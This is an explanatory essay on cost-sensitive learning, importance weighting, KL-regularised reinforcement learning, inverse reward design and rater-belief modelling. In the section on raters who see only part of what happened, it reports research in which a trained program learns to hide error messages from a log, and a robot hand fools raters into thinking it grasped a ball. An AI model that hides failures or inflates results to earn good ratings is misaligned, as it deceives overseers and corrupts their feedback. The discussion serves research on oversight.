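A hospital wants a program that recommends whether to treat a patient. It has the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the disease. A standard learning method is designed to minimize errors, so the program it produces recommends treatment when the probability of disease is above 0.5. The hospital agrees with Dr Adams that missing a case is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, so it wants to treat when the probability is above 0.1.

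Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to get this result by changing only the training set. If the method uses a threshold of $p_0$ and the designer wants one of $p^*$, she multiplies the number of healthy patients in the training set by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\times\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

With $p^*=0.1$ and $p_0=0.5$ this is 1/9, so the hospital keeps a random 100 of its 900 healthy patients in the training data. The program now learns from equal numbers of ill and healthy patients and weights the two errors equally. The hospital started with Adams's prior and losses and built a program that uses Baker's, but the program recommends the same treatments.

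The program's probabilities are now too high for the hospital's patients. To correct them, the hospital can use another of Elkan's results. If $b$ is the proportion of ill patients in the training set, $b'$ the proportion in the hospital, and $p$ the program's probability for one patient, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Fever is three times as common among the ill, and the program gives a patient with fever a 0.75 probability of illness. The corrected odds are $3\times(1/9)=1/3$, a probability of 0.25. Baker and Adams gave the same figures for this patient. The correction assumes that the two groups differ from those in the training set only in size, so that fever, for instance, is still as common among the ill.

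In one domain, *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared resampling the data, moving the decision threshold and adjusting the costs. All three methods produced classifiers on the same curve of correct detections against false alarms.

Elkan nevertheless advised designers to leave the training set alone, estimate probabilities from it, and bring in the costs only when making decisions. He reasoned that some common learning methods respond little, or in the wrong way, to a change in class frequencies. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients by checking one finding after another. Elkan proved that the proportion of ill patients does not affect which checks one standard method chooses, and he expected it to have little effect on other methods' choices. Pruning, which later removes unhelpful checks, is highly sensitive to that proportion.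 If few patients are ill, pruning may leave a tree that classifies everyone as healthy.

The weights a designer assigns to different errors can end up having no effect on a large neural network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports experiments in which errors on one class counted up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most of the ratios, the networks eventually became indistinguishable from networks trained without weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats some of this work on a small scale and reaches the same conclusion.

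Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally analyse the case where the network can separate the training examples perfectly. A simple program has to make some errors, and the weights affect which ones. A network with enough parameters can fit the diagnosis of every patient in the records without error, so the loss is almost zero and multiplying it by nine changes very little.

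Designers can restore part of the weights' effect by penalising large parameters, which prevents a perfect fit. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), how much of the effect returns depends on settings unrelated to the weights. A designer who enters a cost ratio of nine therefore can't assume that the network will act on that ratio. Elkan's advice avoids this problem by applying the costs after training, but it requires accurate probabilities. A network that has memorised its training cases may give new patients probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

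### The reference model and the reward

Developers usually train a language model on text first, then on examples of good responses, and then by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model produces responses and receives a reward for each, often from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual objective as raising the expected reward while keeping the model close to a reference model, the version from just before this stage.

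Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ the same probability for the reference model, and $r(x,y)$ the reward. The objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the reference, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how much a departure from the reference costs. To find the best policy, write $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and combine the two sums:

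$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its total over all responses, $Z(x)$, need not be one. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

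The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes this proof.

The best policy depends on the reference and the reward only through a product, so a developer can change one and make up for it with the other. For each response, choose a positive number $c(x,y)$. Multiply the reference probability by it, renormalise, and set the new reward to

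$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log c(x,y).$$

The factor $c$ cancels in the product. The new objective differs from the old one only by a constant that does not depend on the policy, so the same changes to the policy improve both objectives at every point in training.

Suppose someone with a fever asks a language model for advice, and the only two possible responses are "see a doctor today" and "rest at home". One developer starts with a reference model that recommends a doctor 10% of the time, and gives that response a reward higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Another starts with a reference model that gives each response half the time, and rewards them equally. With $\beta=1$, both developers end up with a model that recommends a doctor half the time.

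A suitable reward can turn the reference policy into any other policy, provided both give every response a positive probability. One such reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the wanted probability to the reference probability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, which it calls a log-density correction. It is positive for responses that the reference policy gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often.

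### Whether the reference is a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, which makes $\pi^*$ a posterior. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule. As in state-by-state rescaling, a factor in the reference can cancel a factor in $e^{r/\beta}$, leaving $\pi^*$ unchanged. A response with probability zero under the reference also has probability zero under $\pi^*$, whatever its reward.

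The reference model gives probabilities to responses, which are acts, whereas a doctor's prior gives them to states. A reference probability of 0.1 for "see a doctor today" means that the model would seldom give that advice, not that the patient is probably healthy. The reward isn't evidence about the patient either, since nobody has observed anything new about him. Beliefs about illness can still enter through both the reference model and the reward, because the model learned from texts about illness and the people who rated the responses had their own opinions about it.

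Unlike a prior over states, the reference also preserves variety and fluency, which developers value. A Bayesian with no uncertainty about the state takes the best act. Korbak and colleagues point out that a language model trained on reward alone would likewise end up giving only its highest-scoring response, and they argue that developers wouldn't want this even if the reward were perfectly accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the reference keeps the model near the kind of responses on which the reward model was trained. The reference therefore partly reflects how much the developers trust the reward. Calling it a prior is useful for the algebra, but it shouldn't be read as the system's beliefs about the world.

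A trained model may also differ from the best policy in the formula. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two procedures that would lead to the same policy if every stage of training ran to completion. One replaces the reference with the current model at the start of each stage. After $i$ completed stages, this gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{ir/\beta}$. The other keeps the original reference and lowers the penalty to $\beta/i$, which gives the same best policy. Replacing the reference worked better in practice. The paper attributes this to the model staying close to the good region it found in the previous stage.

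Developers don't all use a fixed reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run in which the developers kept the penalty but periodically reset the reference to a recent version of the model. It also mentions recipes that drop the penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists further variants, including a reference that averages the model's past parameters. Without a penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer applies, although the starting model can still affect the result if training stops early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from where it began.

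### What the designer expected the system to meet

A designer who writes a reward has her own beliefs about where the system will work. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward doesn't mention lava. When the robot encounters lava, it may follow the reward literally and go straight through.

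For Alice, lava was a null state, so the reward she wrote can't show how bad she thinks it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat her stated reward as evidence about what she wants in the environment she had in mind. They call the problem of working back from the stated reward to the intended one inverse reward design. Let $\tilde r$ be the stated reward, $r^*$ the true one, and $M$ the environment Alice expected. They assume that

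$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*,M)\propto\exp\!\big(\kappa\,E[\,r^*(\xi)\mid\tilde r,M\,]\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is the route a robot following $\tilde r$ would take in $M$, and $\kappa$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. She is likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would truly value in $M$. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine this likelihood with a prior over true rewards.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that crossing a patch of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10 to Alice, with equal probabilities. There is no lava in $M$, so all three values lead to the same behaviour there, and her stated reward leaves their probabilities unchanged. The robot can now take a direct route of 5 steps that crosses the lava or a detour of 9 steps, and each step subtracts 1 from the total. The direct route is worth −5 on average and the detour is worth −9, so a robot that maximised the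 average would still cross. But the direct route is worth −15 in the worst case, so a robot that guards against the worst case takes the detour.

The inference therefore only leaves the robot uncertain about how Alice feels about lava, and the caution comes from a separate decision rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used both in simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps and was absent from the training map. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

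The method recovers Alice's values by assuming that her beliefs are known. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must know the training environment, the rewards she could have written and how a robot would act on each. If she had considered lava and thought it harmless, the robot would be wrong to treat her silence about it as ignorance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that the stated reward is independent of the environment given the true reward. Under that assumption, Alice would have been just as likely to leave lava out if the robot's environment had been full of it.

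### Raters who see only part of what happened

When a reward comes from people's ratings, it depends on what the raters believed they were rating. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what a system did. A rater who sees an observation $o$ gives probability $B(s\mid o)$ to each sequence of events $s$ that could have produced it. If $G(s)$ is the value of the sequence to her, she judges the observation by

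$$\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s),$$

and the higher this is compared with the same sum for another observation, the more likely she is to prefer $o$. Her ratings thus depend on her beliefs and values through their product, just as the doctors' treatments do.

In one of their examples, a program installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. Suppose the rater, Silva, values a failure shown in the log at −5, a hidden failure at −10, and the program doing nothing at 0. When she sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the program hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing. She therefore values the empty log at $0.1\times(-10)=-1$ and prefers it to a log that shows a failure. If the developers train the program on her ratings, it learns to hide failures, the outcome she values least.

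Another rater might think the chance of a hidden failure is 50% and value such a failure at only −2. He too would value the empty log at −1 and would give the same ratings. But he actually prefers a hidden failure to a reported one, so a program that hid its failures would give him what he wants.

A rater can also be too suspicious. If she assumes that a program did nothing whenever it prints nothing, the program may learn to produce long logs, which she dislikes, as evidence that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they use the term deceptive inflation for making results look better than they are. They prove that, if each sequence of events always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by the ratings but not actually best must show at least one of the two, compared with a truly best policy that the ratings don't favour.

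Knowing the rater's beliefs helps the developers infer her values, but may not be enough. If Silva sees only an empty log both when a failure is hidden and when the computer is untouched, the developers can learn only a weighted average of the two values from her ratings. They could learn each value if she also rated a case in which she could see that the computer was untouched. More generally, they can determine the values of all sequences from her ratings, up to a constant, if any change in the rewards for individual situations that alters those values also alters at least one of her averages.

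Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary training never found the best policy, but training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four. In one of those three, other answers were also consistent with the theory, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also proved that when the ratings do determine the values, a small enough mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error.

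No one could write down a real rater's probabilities for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing the rater's beliefs with a short list of features. They recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters watching on video gave it good ratings because they thought it had grasped the ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew about this mistake could attribute the good ratings to grasping, which is what the raters thought they saw.

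To separate the values of two features, the developers need videos in which the rater believes the features are present in different proportions. If she thinks every grasp is also smooth, the developers can learn only the combined value of grasping and smoothness from her ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings are enough if the features of everything that could happen are combinations of the features the rater believes she has seen. They propose using large pretrained models to represent her features, but their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

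### Updating a probability and overwriting it

Two programs at the hospital both treat at a likelihood ratio above 1. The first has a prior of 0.1 and assigns a cost of 9 to a missed case and 1 to an unnecessary treatment. The second has a prior of 0.5 and equal costs. New evidence then multiplies the odds of disease by 3.86 in both programs, which raises the first program's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.79. Both now treat at a likelihood ratio above 0.26.

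If an engineer instead replaces the probability in each program with 0.3, the results differ.

| | Prior 0.1, costs 9 and 1 | Prior 0.5, equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold after multiplying the prior odds by 3.86 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Threshold after overwriting the prior with 0.3 | 0.26 | 2.33 |

Multiplying the odds keeps any part of them that came from the loss function, while overwriting them removes it. Suppose the hospital trained the second program on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and the disease has since become three times as common. If the engineer overwrites the old figure of 0.5 with 0.3, the program will recommend treatment for fewer patients than before, because the old figure included the ninefold weight on a missed case and the new one does not. The new threshold of 2.33 would be right if the hospital had believed that half its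 patients were ill and had considered the two errors equally bad. The program's earlier recommendations would have been the same in either case, so the engineer needs a record of how the hospital chose the figure.

Changing the losses causes the same problem. If the hospital decides that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm and enters this ratio in both programs, the programs' original thresholds change to 2.25 and 0.25.

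The two language models that recommended a doctor half the time would also start to differ in how often they recommend one if their developers replaced the reference. If the new reference recommended a doctor 30% of the time and each model kept its old rewards, the first model would recommend a doctor 79% of the time and the second 30%.

Some recent training methods make changes of this kind on purpose. In on-policy distillation, a student model produces responses and learns to give them the probabilities that a teacher model would. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that this is the same as reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the reference's. Any reference that gives every response a positive probability will do, because it cancels out. But if the developers multiply the reward by $\lambda$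 and leave the penalty alone, the best policy is proportional to

$$q(y\mid x)^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda},$$

where $q$ is the teacher's policy, and the reference no longer cancels unless $\lambda=1$. Suppose the teacher recommends a doctor 60% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, so does the student, whatever the reference. With $\lambda=2$, the student does so 69% of the time if the reference does so 50% of the time, and 90% if the reference does so 20% of the time.

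*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports that values of $\lambda$ above one could improve performance in mathematics and programming. When a strong teacher trained a weaker student, using an earlier version of the teacher as the reference improved performance further. The choice of reference makes no difference when the two parts have equal weight, but it changes what the objective rewards when their weights differ.

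A component can also cause trouble when someone reuses it for another purpose. Elkan discusses a table of costs published with a set of German loan records, in which refusing a good customer costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. He objects that the two refusals should have the same entry, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid. The bank would still make the right loans using the table, because the difference between lending and refusing is correct for each kind of customer. But if the bank used it to forecast profits, the totals would be wrong. Four repaid loans should leave the bank 8 units better off than one case of each of the four outcomes, but the table gives a difference of 6.

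A hospital that runs its program unchanged, on the same kinds of patients, can ignore the split between probabilities and costs. It needs to know the split before it changes only the probabilities or only the costs, gives the probabilities to someone planning hospital beds, or moves the program to a town where the disease is more common. Following Elkan's advice to leave the training data unchanged and enter the costs separately makes these steps easier, if the program's probabilities are accurate.
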